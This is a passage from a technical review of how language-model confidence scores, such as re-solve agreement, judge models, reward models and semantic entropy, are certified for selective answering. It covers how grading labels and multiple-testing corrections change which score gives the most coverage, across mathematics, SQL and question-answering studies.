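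PriceCheck leads the better judge row by 11 points at a 1% target and by 4 points at 1.5%, but trails by 2 points at 2%. The re-solve votes suit strict targets: three agreeing re-solves accepted 1,665 of the 2,326 answers, and only 3 of those were wrong. But even the most permissive schedule releases only about 80% of answers, because re-solves often fail to reproduce a correct one. On two splits, 22 of the 23 schedules passed at 1.5%, and the one with the highest coverage answered only 81%. The judge's threshold, by contrast, can keep moving down to release more answers as the target loosens.

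To certify a 0.5% error rate across its 23 schedules, PriceCheck needed at least 1,224 accepted answers without an error. The ten splits by problem had at most 1,169 calibration answers each, so it could not certify on any of them, regardless of the votes. It certified on all five of the larger splits. The judge, which had to correct for only six rules, needed 956 accepted answers without an error and did not certify on any split.

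### Why the model's own confidence certified nothing

With 95.7% of answers right and a 1.5% target, right answers have to clear the threshold at 2.92 times the rate of wrong ones. Lee and colleagues measured these rates for each check, with the thresholds for the two confidence scores set where they separated right from wrong answers best:

| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Ratio |
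|---|---|---|---|
| One re-solve, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 8.9 |
| Backward probe, 8B model, one draw | 70.1% | 10.8% | 6.5 |
| Mean log-probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 2.0 |
| P(True) | 72.5% | 54.5% | 1.3 |

Both confidence scores have ratios below the required 2.92, even before adjusting for the finite size of the calibration set. Stricter thresholds could have had higher ratios, but none of those tested passed, including one that abstained on half the answers.

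P(True) and the judge use almost the same question, but their AUROCs were 0.557 and 0.923. The difference is probably due to the information and reasoning each method allowed. P(True) came from a prompt with the problem and the final answer, with reasoning switched off, so the model had to judge a competition problem in a single step. The judge had the full written solution and could reason before answering. P(True) did much better on multiple-choice science questions in Phalod's experiment, where a single step may be enough. These results are therefore evidence against one-step self-assessment on hard reasoning problems, but weaker evidence about factual questions.

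A high AUROC didn't guarantee coverage. The outcome reward model had an AUROC of 0.811, against 0.875 for the process reward model with its default way of combining steps, but the outcome reward model certified a fifth as often at the 1.5% target. It gave only 86 distinct scores across all the answers, so large groups of answers tied.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters on the calibration labels. They trained four classifiers, each on three quarters of the calibration answers, and used each to score the remaining quarter. They then used the average of the four to score the test answers. The version with the longest input (8,192 tokens) had an AUROC of 0.823 and certified on 3 of 15 splits, for an average coverage of 8.4%.

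This is weak evidence against trained scores in general. A calibration half contained only about 50 wrong answers, so each classifier learned from fewer than 40. The classifiers also took text as input instead of activations. And the certificate doesn't strictly apply, because the calibration scores came from four separate classifiers and the test scores from their average.

### What the votes cost

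A single re-solve by the 8B model takes 5,384 tokens on average because the model reasons at length. Reaching 76.1% coverage by re-solving takes about 15,000 generated tokens per answer, including the answers the system then withholds. The judge reaches 71.9% coverage with at most 1,024 generated tokens per answer, roughly a fifteenth as many. Process reward models generate no text.

To see how much the scheduling contributes, Lee and colleagues also certified plain agreement, the share of a fixed number of re-solves that match the answer:

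| Score | Generated tokens per answer | Coverage at a 1.5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over 2 re-solves | 10,768 | 39.7% |
| Agreement over 3 re-solves | 16,152 | 72.2% |
| Agreement over 4 re-solves | 21,536 | 73.6% |
| Agreement over 8 re-solves | 43,071 | 75.7% |
| Agreement over 16 re-solves | 86,142 | 76.2% |
| Scheduled re-solves (PriceCheck) | 15,028 | 76.1% |

With three re-solves, plain agreement matches the better judge almost exactly. So most of PriceCheck's performance comes from agreement, and stopping early adds about four points at the same budget. It helps because most answers settle quickly. Two agreeing re-solves end a race, and the tokens saved go to the undecided answers.

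A single re-solve released 76.4% of the answers with a 0.68% error rate, at a third of PriceCheck's cost, but it often failed to certify when tested as one of 23 rules. On a calibration half, we would expect about 890 accepted answers and 6 errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. That passes at δ = 5% but not at δ/23, about 0.0022, the threshold for testing 23 rules. If the answers were independent, an operator who had committed to this one rule in advance would usually have been able to use it.

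Using a smaller model for some of the re-solves reduces compute. One schedule starts with three re-solves by a 1.7B model. It releases the answer if all three agree, abstains if none do, and passes the rest to a race with the 8B model. Among passing schedules with at least 60% calibration coverage, Lee and colleagues looked for the one that used the fewest tokens, weighting each token by the size of the model that wrote it. They selected this schedule on three of the five splits that held out a model. On those splits it answered 77.7% of questions and used under a third as many weighted tokens as the 8B race. The saving in computing time is smaller. For a close variant, they estimate about 14 seconds of accelerator time per answer, against 20 for the race.

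### How far the mathematics result carries

The main weakness is the dependence between answers to the same problem. The 2,326 answers cover only 492 problems, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. Lee and colleagues computed 95% upper bounds on the error rate over all the answers, first as if they were independent, and then after shrinking the counts to the number of distinct problems:

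| Rule | Bound, answers independent | Bound, counting problems |
|---|---|---|
| Three re-solves agree | 0.47% | 1.20% |
| Race: two agree before three disagree | 0.91% | 1.64% |
| Process reward model, at similar coverage | 1.41% | 2.14% |

The re-solve votes still lead the reward model, but the race, which PriceCheck chose on seven of the 15 splits, no longer has a bound under 1.5%. When Lee and colleagues kept only one answer per problem for calibration, none of 300 trials certified any schedule at the 1.5% target with the 23-rule correction. Even if every accepted answer is correct, the test needs at least 406 of them, which is 83% of the 492 problems, and no schedule accepts that many. The 76.1% is therefore a fair basis for comparing the scores, but someone with 500 labelled problems could not certify that coverage this way.

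The held-out results are more reassuring about the error rate, which ranged from 0% to 1.06% across the 15 splits. But in five splits, the test problems also appeared in calibration, with a different model's answers. The other ten splits, made by problem, are closer to real use, although their calibration sets are smaller. On those ten, PriceCheck's coverage fell to 74.2%, and the judge's coverage with six thresholds fell to 66.2%.

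The share answered is also overstated for every score, because Lee and colleagues excluded attempts that produced no answer a program could extract. Of the five models' 2,500 attempts, 169 failed this way, mostly because they ran out of tokens. A deployed system would have to abstain on these, which lowers 76.1% to about 71% of all attempts.

Lee and colleagues were also testing their own method against other people's. They tuned the rivals with some care, choosing the judge's prompt from four by its AUROC, giving the reward model the combination of step scores that certified the most coverage, and searching 508 rules for the best 24 to give it. The search raised the reward model's coverage by less than half a point. In a stricter design that counted this search against both methods, PriceCheck still led. The rivals' thresholds depended on the calibration scores, though not on the labels,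 so the test is only approximate for them. All the answering models and the judge's family share one base model. The study doesn't include a larger judge, which might do much better.

### Six scores on database queries

Liu and colleagues used a looser certificate on a different task. Four models translated 508 English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For each question the system drew 50 queries, ran them, and grouped those that returned the same table. It answered with a query from the largest group. Six scores then decided whether to give that answer:

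- the share of queries in the largest group
- semantic entropy, computed over the groups
- the sum of the squared group shares, which is the chance that two random samples agree
- the number of groups, with fewer meaning more confident
- the mean over the 50 queries of the log-probability per token
- the maximum of the same quantity

Liu and colleagues used conformal risk control as the certificate, with a 10% target for marginal risk. Each question had the same answer under every score, so only the decision to release it could differ. They repeated the comparison on 200 random halves of the questions, and again with different databases for calibration and testing.

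Across the 48 combinations of score, model and kind of split, the system answered between 72% and 98% of the questions. This percentage varied less between scores than between models. It also varied much less than in mathematics, although the two kinds of score ranked answers quite differently. On the 32B version of Kwai-AutoSQL, the largest-group share had an AUROC of 0.846 and the mean log-probability 0.711. On XiYanSQL, the strongest model, the mean log-probability had the higher AUROC, 0.704 against 0.668.

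The loose target probably explains most of this. By the labels used for calibration, the four models got roughly 10% to 16% of the questions wrong when they answered everything. To meet a marginal target of 10%, the system therefore has to avoid only a few percentage points of error, and almost none with XiYanSQL. Even a mediocre score can identify enough of the wrong answers to do that. The models, however, differ in how much error the system has to avoid, which directly affects coverage.

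How the system grouped the samples mattered more than which formula it applied to the groups. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table on one database. For example, grouping people by name gives the same result as grouping them by ID unless two people share a name. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran every query on 24 to 59 extra test databases for each original, and put two queries in the same group only if their results matched on all of them.

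When at most 5% of all questions could get a wrong answer, as judged by the stricter databases, the system couldn't answer any questions with the original grouping on any of the four models. With the stricter grouping, it answered 58.7% of questions on the 32B Kwai model, 55.6% on the 14B version, and 63.3% on OmniSQL. At a 10% limit, the difference between the two groupings shrank to between 0.4 and 8.9 percentage points.

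The original grouping failed because of ties at the highest score. It gives that score to every question whose samples all land in one group, and this block alone contained wrong answers on more than 5% of all questions. Stricter grouping moves some questions with hidden disagreement out of the block and down the ranking. Drawing 50 samples instead of 10 also helped a little, shrinking the block by 2 to 14 points depending on the model.

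These coverage figures are not certified. Liu and colleagues computed them after the main experiment and chose each threshold on the same 508 questions they used to measure its risk. They also used the same databases to form the groups and to decide which answers counted as correct, which can favour the stricter grouping. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, they confirmed a clear ranking advantage on only one of the models.

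The stricter grouping compares the system's own samples with one another, so an operator can use it without reference answers. But it does require the extra databases, which someone has to build for each new database structure.

### The same score with a different threshold procedure

Changing the procedure that sets the threshold can move coverage more than changing the score. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) tested several procedures on the same answers, scores and splits. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, which has medical multiple-choice questions. The target was a selective risk of 15%. The table shows averages over the two models and 100 splits, and the last column gives the range across models and question sets.

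| Threshold procedure | Coverage, CoQA | Coverage, MedMCQA | Splits with test error above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 33.3% | 44.9% | 0–1% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound | 39.1% | 51.4% | 1–3% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 46.2% | 58.7% | 7–14% |
| Expected-total rule | 49.5% | 62.0% | 18–27% |
| Threshold that just meets the target | 58.6% | 64.3% | 61–72% |

Lin and Dong's rule gives about 7 points more coverage than the Clopper-Pearson bound because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee applies to the average error rate and holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. The rule also exceeded the target error rate several times as often as the bound did.

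Changing the score while keeping Lin and Dong's rule made a smaller difference. On CoQA, word-sequence entropy, a variant of semantic entropy that gives more weight to the words that matter to the meaning, raised coverage by 3.5 points over semantic entropy on both models. On MedMCQA, the entropy of the four option probabilities beat the largest option probability by 3.9 points on Llama and 3.3 on Qwen. If one score were calibrated with Clopper-Pearson and another with Lin and Dong's rule, the worse score could easily come out ahead.

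The exact figures should be read with caution because some of them can't be right. On MedMCQA with Qwen, releasing the most confident half of the answers gave a 17.4% error rate, so 8.7% of all questions got a wrong answer. The Clopper-Pearson procedure released 54.9% of the answers with an 11.6% error rate, so 6.4% of all questions got a wrong answer. Both procedures release answers from the top of the same confidence ranking, so the larger group should contain at least as many wrong answers as the smaller one. Variation between splits is unlikely to explain the gap.

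The rule also fails as printed. It goes down the ranking, adding 0.85 for each wrong answer and subtracting 0.15 for each right one, and requires the running total to stay below about −0.85 at every step. After the first answer the total can't be lower than −0.15, so with a score that has no ties, the rule would never release anything at a 15% target. The published coverage must come from some other version of the rule.

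The Clopper-Pearson baseline in that experiment follows Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), who apply the bound to selective question answering in *COIN*. COIN computes the bound at every candidate threshold and keeps the most permissive threshold that meets the target. They tested it on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with five language models, and on a set of questions about images with five vision-language models. They mainly compare it with conformal alignment, which trains a predictor of correctness and then compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. COIN released more of the correct answers under the same error limit.

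That measure, often called power, differs from coverage, the share of questions answered. If a model is right on a share π of questions, a system with power t and selective risk R answers a share πt/(1 − R) of them. At a 5% selective risk, a power of 60% means 44% coverage for a model that is right 70% of the time and 32% for one that is right half the time.

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies the same approach to models that operate a computer, which predict where to click from a screenshot and an instruction. It samples ten clicks, groups them into regions of the screen, and computes three measures of disagreement: the gap between the top two regions, the entropy over all regions, and one minus the sum of the regions' squared shares. The score is a fixed weighted sum of the three. It corresponds to semantic entropy for text, with nearby clicks grouped instead of answers that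 have the same meaning.

When the score shows too much disagreement, the system passes the task to a stronger model. With the 7B version of Holo1.5 as the first model and a 34% error target, the pair got 58.66% of the tasks right, 5.38 points more than Google's Gemini alone. The certificate limits errors only among the clicks the small model makes itself. The target allows about a third of those clicks to be wrong, which reflects how difficult the benchmark was for every model involved.

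COIN and SafeGround describe the same rule for choosing the threshold, which picks the most permissive of many passing thresholds without the needed correction for the number tried. Lee and colleagues do make this correction, which is another reason not to compare their coverage with that of COIN or SafeGround.

In an older comparison, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers from a model, had the model judge which of them matched, and used the amount of agreement as the confidence score. They calibrated this score to keep the rate of wrong answers under a limit and compared it with log-probability scores. With the agreement score, the model abstained much less often on a set of questions with long answers. The two kinds of score performed about equally well on TriviaQA, where the answers are a few words long. This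 fits the weakness of likelihood scores on free-form text.

### The coverage figures side by side

The table lists the results that include a coverage figure. Rows are comparable only if they share a task, a target and a type of guarantee.

| Signal | Task | Model | Target | Type of guarantee | Coverage | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-solves | Competition mathematics | Five fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | Selective risk, high probability | 76.1% | Lee and colleagues |
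| Agreement over 3 re-solves | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 72.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| Prompted judge | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 69.5–71.9% | Lee and colleagues |
| Process reward model | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 55.9–66.6% | Lee and colleagues |
| Outcome reward model | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 7.7–10.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| Text classifier trained on calibration labels | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 8.4% | Lee and colleagues |
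| P(True) or mean log-probability | Same | Same | 1.5% | Same | 0% | Lee and colleagues |
| Six agreement, entropy and likelihood scores | Questions to SQL | Four SQL models, 14B to 32B | 10% | Marginal risk, on average | 72–98% | Liu and colleagues |
| Largest-group share, stricter grouping | Questions to SQL | Three of the four | 5% | None (marginal risk, measured afterwards) | 55.6–63.3% | Liu and colleagues |
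| Semantic entropy | CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | Selective risk, on average, large samples only | 39.1–46.3% | Lin and Dong |
| Word-sequence entropy | CoQA | Same two | 15% | Same | 42.6–49.8% | Lin and Dong |
| Largest option probability | MedMCQA | Same two | 15% | Same | 51.4–58.8% | Lin and Dong |
| Entropy of option probabilities | MedMCQA | Same two | 15% | Same | 55.3–62.1% | Lin and Dong |

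None of these three studies tests all five main kinds of signal: token likelihood, sampled agreement, semantic entropy, verbalized confidence and trained probes. Lee and colleagues test likelihood and agreement but not semantic entropy, and their trained classifier isn't an activation probe. Liu and colleagues test likelihood, agreement and an entropy over execution results. Lin and Dong test semantic entropy and option probabilities, but on different question sets. None of the three tests verbalized confidence or activation probes, so comparisons of those two with other signals still rely mostly on AUROC and uncertified curves.

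## How correctness labels change which score looks best

Every coverage figure in the previous sections depends on a rule that marked each answer right or wrong. The rule might compare the answer with a reference text, run a program or use another model's judgment. Mistakes in this marking can change the measured error rate and which confidence score looks best, even when the answers and scores stay the same.

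Two kinds of mistake affect the error rate. Among the answers the system gives, let a be the share of right answers that the rule marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If the true selective risk is R, the certificate works with

measured risk = (1 − R)a + R(1 − b)

A grading rule that is too strict reduces coverage. If it marks 5% of right answers wrong, a score that accepts only right answers still has a measured risk of 5%, so the test at a 5% target will almost always fail. A rule that is too lenient can let the true risk exceed the target. If it marks no right answers wrong but marks 40% of wrong answers right, a measured risk of 5% means a true risk of 8.3%.

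Even random labeling mistakes can change which score answers more questions. Suppose the rule flips 3% of labels at random. If the true risk is R, the measured risk is 3% + 0.94R, so a 15% target allows a true risk of only 12.8%. Without these flips, scores A and B, the two invented scores with the same AUROC of 0.725, answered 49.8% and 59.2% of the questions at a 15% target. With them, score A still answers 46.3%, but score B answers none because its true risk never falls below 13.3%.

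### Exact match and entailment

Exact match, the strictest common rule, marks an answer right only if it is identical to the reference. That works for a classifier choosing from a fixed list of labels, but a free-text answer can be worded correctly in many ways. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm of using exact match for free text. When asked who plays Draco Malfoy, the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca answered Tom Felton, but the reference was his full name, Thomas Andrew Felton. The system calibrated on exact match withheld the answer, while one calibrated on meaning released it.

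Their alternative rule is entailment, which counts an answer as right if the reference follows logically from it. Under this rule, they hand-labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca to questions from Natural Questions. The certificate was a high-probability bound on selective risk, with a 25% target and δ of 2%. Over 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5 answers, with whole-answer probability as the score, calibration met the target every time with entailment labels and never with exact match.

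When no threshold can be certified at the target error rate, the procedure still returns one, along with the higher bound it reached. With exact match as the correctness label, 55.0% of the GPT-3.5 answers passed the returned threshold. By the hand labels, only 13.4% of those were wrong, which is well below the target that the procedure could not certify using exact match.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried a second score, the agreement between the answer and repeated samples. The table gives GPT-3.5's coverage under both rules on Natural Questions and on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set.

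| Questions | Calibration labels | Target met | Coverage, answer probability | Coverage, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 25% target | Exact match | No | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Natural Questions, 25% target | Entailment | Yes | about 65% | 86.0% |
| SQuAD, 15% target | Exact match | No | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| SQuAD, 15% target | Entailment | Yes | 89.6% | 31.9% |

The two scores look about equally good when answers are labeled by exact match. With entailment labels, one score leads by 21 points on one dataset, and the other leads by 58 points on the other dataset. The SQuAD figure probably understates how well agreement performs. Only 4.6% of the released answers were wrong, far below the 15% target, so the search for a threshold may have stopped too early.

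Entailment also has gaps, because an answer that implies the reference counts as correct even if it adds a false detail. People apply the rule loosely, too. In one printed example, the reference gives a film's release date as December 25, 2008, and the answer gives only 2008. That answer doesn't imply the reference, but it is labeled correct.

### Word overlap and judge models

To decide whether an answer is correct, most studies of confidence scores on question answering measure how many words it shares with the reference, compare the two texts with a small language model, or ask a large model to judge. Most use neither exact match nor hand labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested seven such rules on eight confidence scores, four models and four question sets. The ranking of the scores by AUROC changed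 with the rule.

Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as the main cause. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, in its usual form gives long answers lower marks because their extra words don't appear in a short reference. Summed likelihood also penalises length, which is part of why it agrees with ROUGE-L labels. When they used length as a confidence score, it was competitive if the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but it came last if they came from a judge model.

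They also had four people label each of 450 answers. Two kinds of model-based rule, a prompted judge and AlignScore (a model trained to check whether one text supports another), agreed best with these labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words in the answer. The order of the scores was fairly stable under these three rules. The other rules depended heavily on the cut-off that turns a similarity value into right or wrong, and the best cut-off differed between question sets.

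The same effect lets a researcher make a favoured score look good. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three across their test settings, once with labels averaged over several judges and once with whichever labelling rule suited that score best.

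| Score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Likelihood of the model's most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

Thirteen of the 14 scores did better when the rule for labelling answers correct was chosen to favour them. Likelihood overtakes semantic entropy when each is evaluated under its most favourable rule, and answer length, which contains no information about the model's certainty, ranks in the top three more than half the time.

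Random labelling errors do less harm to AUROC than they do to coverage. If half the answers are right and the rule flips a share p of the labels at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p

At p = 10%, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. A different mix of right and wrong answers changes the amount of shrinkage equally for every score. The order changes only when the labeling errors are correlated with something a score also measures, as they are with length.

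Judge models also have this problem, though it is harder to see. If the same model computes the confidence score and labels the answers, as gpt-oss-120b did in the biography comparison, it may make the same mistakes in both. Santilli and colleagues add that an answer's vocabulary or style might influence both a judge and a verbalized confidence score. Judges' labels also vary between runs and prompts. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of an AUROC measured with one judge reached 0.04, larger than many of the gaps between scores. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved the standard deviation.

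### Marking a database query with one database or many

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code or mathematics. But a program can also be too lenient or too strict. In the benchmark used to compare six scores on database queries, a query counts as correct if it returns the same table as a reference query. The benchmark has only one database for each set of tables, so a wrong query can return the same table by coincidence.

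Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens before running their main experiment. In the Spider benchmark, they found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries gave identical results on the supplied database. Only 3 of those pairs still matched on every database in the stricter test suite, which adds dozens of databases. They also made small edits to reference queries, such as dropping a condition, and kept the 832 edited queries that gave a different result somewhere in the suite. On the supplied database, 7.0% of these still matched the reference result and so counted as correct.

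They then used labels from the supplied database to set a threshold with a 10% target for marginal risk. On held-out answers, the four models' marginal risk was between 8.9% and 11.0% by the supplied database's labels, and 2.73 to 10.23 points higher by the test suite's labels. The increase was smallest for XiYanSQL, the strongest model, and close to 10 points for the 32B Kwai model.

The suite never accepts an answer that the supplied database rejects, so the risk could only go up. The finding is how much it rose. The rise appeared for all six scores, even the two likelihood scores, which use no database. Abstention helped little, because the scores still released 61% to 95% of the answers on which the two sets of labels disagreed.

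The stricter labels can also be wrong. An AI reviewer examined the answers that the supplied database accepted and the suite rejected, and judged only 26.1% of them to be real mistakes. It attributed the rest to vague questions, unrealistic test data and faulty reference queries. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so the benchmark marks the model's correct number as wrong. Two SQL experts later checked a sample of the reference queries, and from their results Liu and colleagues estimate that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query.

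Two other experts then judged the answers themselves, covering 1,028 distinct queries from two of the models. They agreed with each other on whether the answer was correct for 97.9% of the queries. The table gives the marginal risk of the same certified system under three sets of labels.

| Model | Supplied database | Test suite | SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL, 32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
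| Kwai-AutoSQL, 32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The system was set to answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly, and the certificate held under the labels it used, but the experts found an error rate nearly twice that high. The suite's stricter labels were not a safe substitute either, since they underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers the suite accepted were wrong, as were only about 37% of those it rejected.

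These results cover two models, one set of samples per model and one benchmark. Some questions were too vague to judge, and Liu and colleagues tried several ways of counting them. With every method, the risk based on the experts' judgments was at least 6 points above the system's own figure.

### Scores built from the same source as the labels

In that study, the database that groups the sampled queries for the agreement scores also marks the answers. Liu and colleagues separated the two roles by building each score from one source and marking it with the other. These are the AUROCs for the 32B Kwai model:

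| Score | Labels from the supplied database | Labels from the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-group share, groups from the supplied database | 0.846 | 0.743 |
| Largest-group share, groups from the test suite | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.711 | 0.682 |

Each version of the agreement score does better under labels from the source that built it, in all 16 combinations of four agreement scores and four models. If the suite's labels were merely harder to predict, both versions would have done worse under them.

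On XiYanSQL, the better score depends on whether the groups and correctness labels come from the supplied database or the test suite. Mean log-probability beats the largest-group share by 0.704 to 0.668 when both come from the supplied database, but the largest-group share wins by 0.744 to 0.722 when both come from the test suite.

Stricter grouping may look better because it uncovers real disagreement between the samples, and so predicts mistakes better, or because the groups and the suite's labels share the same quirks. The experts' labels help distinguish these explanations because they came from neither the grouping nor the suite. With the experts' labels, on questions where both versions gave the same query, stricter grouping raised the AUROC by 6.96 points (on a 100-point scale) on the Kwai model. The 95% interval ran from about 2 to 12 points, so it included the 9.2-point gain that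 the suite's labels gave for the same answers. On XiYanSQL the gain was 1.53 points, which could be chance, and the interval ended at 4.3, well below the 8.3 points from the suite's labels. Stricter grouping therefore seems to help on the Kwai model, but most of its apparent advantage on XiYanSQL disappears with the experts' labels.

Both versions also perform much worse when judged by the experts' labels. Their AUROCs were 0.627 and 0.697 on the Kwai model, and 0.560 and 0.575 on XiYanSQL, not far above chance. The expert comparison covers only ways of grouping, so it doesn't show whether agreement or likelihood is the better score for these answers.

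Splitting the test databases doesn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues used half of the suite to group the answers and the other half to grade them, the AUROC fell by at most 1.3 points, but both halves still compared answers with the same reference queries, including faulty ones. Semantic entropy could have the same problem on ordinary text if one entailment model both groups the samples and grades the answers.

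### Checking a sample by hand

An operator can find out how much the labels matter by marking some answers by hand. Liu and colleagues' expert audit is a good model for this:

1. Draw answers at random from above and below the threshold, and record what share of each group the sample contains. The answers below the threshold are needed to compare rankings.
2. Shuffle them, and hide the confidence score, the automatic label and the reference answer. The SQL experts saw only the question, the table structure and one query.
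3. Have two people mark each answer separately, and make them check it. The SQL experts had to run every query.
4. Allow a verdict of "the question is unclear", and decide before marking starts how to count it.
5. Recompute the error rate among the released answers, and then each score's coverage at the error target and its AUROC, weighting the two groups by their true sizes.

A small sample can reveal an error rate far above the target. If the true selective risk is 5%, fewer than 1 in 200 samples of 100 released answers will contain 12 or more mistakes. Showing that the risk is below 5% takes far more labels. Even with 300 answers, the exact test allows only 8 mistakes, or 2.7%.

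Comparing two scores also takes more labels. With about 460 usable expert labels per model, the standard error of the AUROC difference between the two groupings was 1.4 points on XiYanSQL and 2.4 on the Kwai model. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap of about 5 points. With 100 labels, the standard error roughly doubles and only very large gaps are detectable.

If the hand labels disagree with the automatic ones, the operator can use them to correct the certificate. Among the released answers,

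true error rate = share marked wrong automatically + share wrongly marked right − share wrongly marked wrong

Lee, Kim and colleagues turn this identity into a guarantee. They estimate the last two shares from hand-labelled answers and the first from a much larger set marked by an entailment model, with a safety margin on each. With GPT-3.5 and 10,000 automatically marked answers, this certified 73.3% coverage at the 25% target. The same entailment model computes their agreement score, so its mistakes could favour that score, but they estimate those mistakes from the hand labels and allow for them in the bound.

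The hand-marked sample may also show that a different score covers more questions. An operator who switches scores for that reason needs hand-marked answers from outside that sample to certify the new threshold.

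## Choosing a score with a limited number of labels

If an operator runs the binomial test on several confidence scores using the same labelled calibration set, then deploys the passing score with the most coverage, the guarantee no longer holds. Each test may be correct on its own, but the failure probability δ covers only one test.

Suppose ten scores each accept 300 calibration answers, and each score's true error rate on accepted answers is just over 5%, so none should pass at a 5% target. The exact test allows 8 errors among 300, so each score has about a 3.4% chance of passing by luck. If the scores' errors were independent, at least one would pass in about 29% of calibration draws, and the operator would deploy it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula. If N independent tests each have a false-pass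 probability of δ, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. At δ = 5%, that is 23% for 5 tests and 72% for 25. Scores computed on the same answers are usually correlated, which lowers these figures by an amount the operator doesn't know.

Choosing by coverage makes this worse. A threshold that is too loose accepts more answers than a safe one, so if it passes by luck, it will often have the highest coverage.

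Each threshold on a score counts as a separate rule. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one whose Clopper-Pearson bound met a 10% target, without correcting for the 100. With δ at 5%, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits, depending on the model. The missing correction is a more likely cause than the small calibration set (about 586 questions) that they blame. They also call the bound loose, but a loose bound would make violations rarer. Noise in the test sets probably contributed too, since a system with a true error rate of 9.5% will exceed 10% on some of them.

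*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains the problem as a loss of exchangeability. Calibration questions that helped choose the model are no longer interchangeable with the next question, which played no part in the choice. The paper's remedy is to repeat the selection with the next question included. This restores only an average guarantee for sets of candidate answers, so an operator who needs a high-probability limit on selective risk has to use another method.

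### Two routes that keep the guarantee

An operator can divide the labels into a comparison set and a certification set. The operator can use the comparison set in any way, including to tune prompts, try hundreds of thresholds and change the list of scores halfway through. The operator then freezes one score and one threshold, and tests that rule on the certification set at the full δ.

The alternative is to use every label for testing. The operator fixes all m rules before looking at any label and accepts a rule only if its p-value is at most δ/m (the Bonferroni correction). The probability of accepting any rule falsely is then at most δ, however correlated the scores are, so the operator may deploy any accepted rule, including the one with the most coverage.

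If a rule accepts n calibration answers and none are wrong, its p-value is (1 − α)^n. It can therefore pass only if

n ≥ ln(δ/m) / ln(1 − α)

At α = δ = 5%, the correction has these effects:

| Rules tested | p each rule needs | Accepted answers needed with no errors | Errors allowed among 300 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 8 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 122 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 3 |
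| 500 | 0.01% | 180 | 2 |

The minimum number of accepted answers grows slowly with the number of rules and quickly as the target error rate α falls. At α = 1.5%, each of the 23 rules in Lee and colleagues' PriceCheck needs at least 406 accepted answers.

Splitting the labels in half makes a good threshold about as hard to certify as correcting for 25 rules does. If a threshold accepts 300 of all the labelled answers, it accepts about 150 in half of them. The uncorrected test allows 2 errors in those 150, and the corrected test allows 4 in all 300. A threshold with a true error rate of 1% passes about four times in five either way. With a short list of rules, correcting is therefore more likely to certify a good threshold, and it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong score on half the data. With a long list, or one the operator can't write down in advance, splitting is better.

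Fixed-sequence testing, which Kotte's scan used, is a third option that works with either route. It tests the rules in order, each at the full δ, until one fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any order is valid if the operator sets it before testing, although some orders certify more than others. An operator with five scores could test each score's thresholds from strict to loose at a fifth of δ. Each threshold would need p ≤ 1%, which takes 90 accepted answers without an error, regardless of the number of thresholds. With the plain correction, testing 100 thresholds on each score would take 180 such answers.

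### What the correction and the split cost in PriceCheck

Lee and colleagues ran their schedules with and without the correction. At their strictest target, 0.5%, the uncorrected exact test and a simpler rule that accepts any schedule whose calibration error is within the target each certified a schedule on all 15 splits. Both methods then exceeded the target on test data. With the correction, the exact test certified a schedule on only 5 of the 15 splits, and none of those schedules exceeded the target.

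They also tested a nested protocol that counts the cost of designing the list of rules. In each of 20 repeats, it divides the mathematics problems into three parts:

1. On the design third, it searches 87 possible schedules. It keeps those with the highest coverage whose error bound meets one of four targets, plus a few of the cheapest, up to 20 in all.
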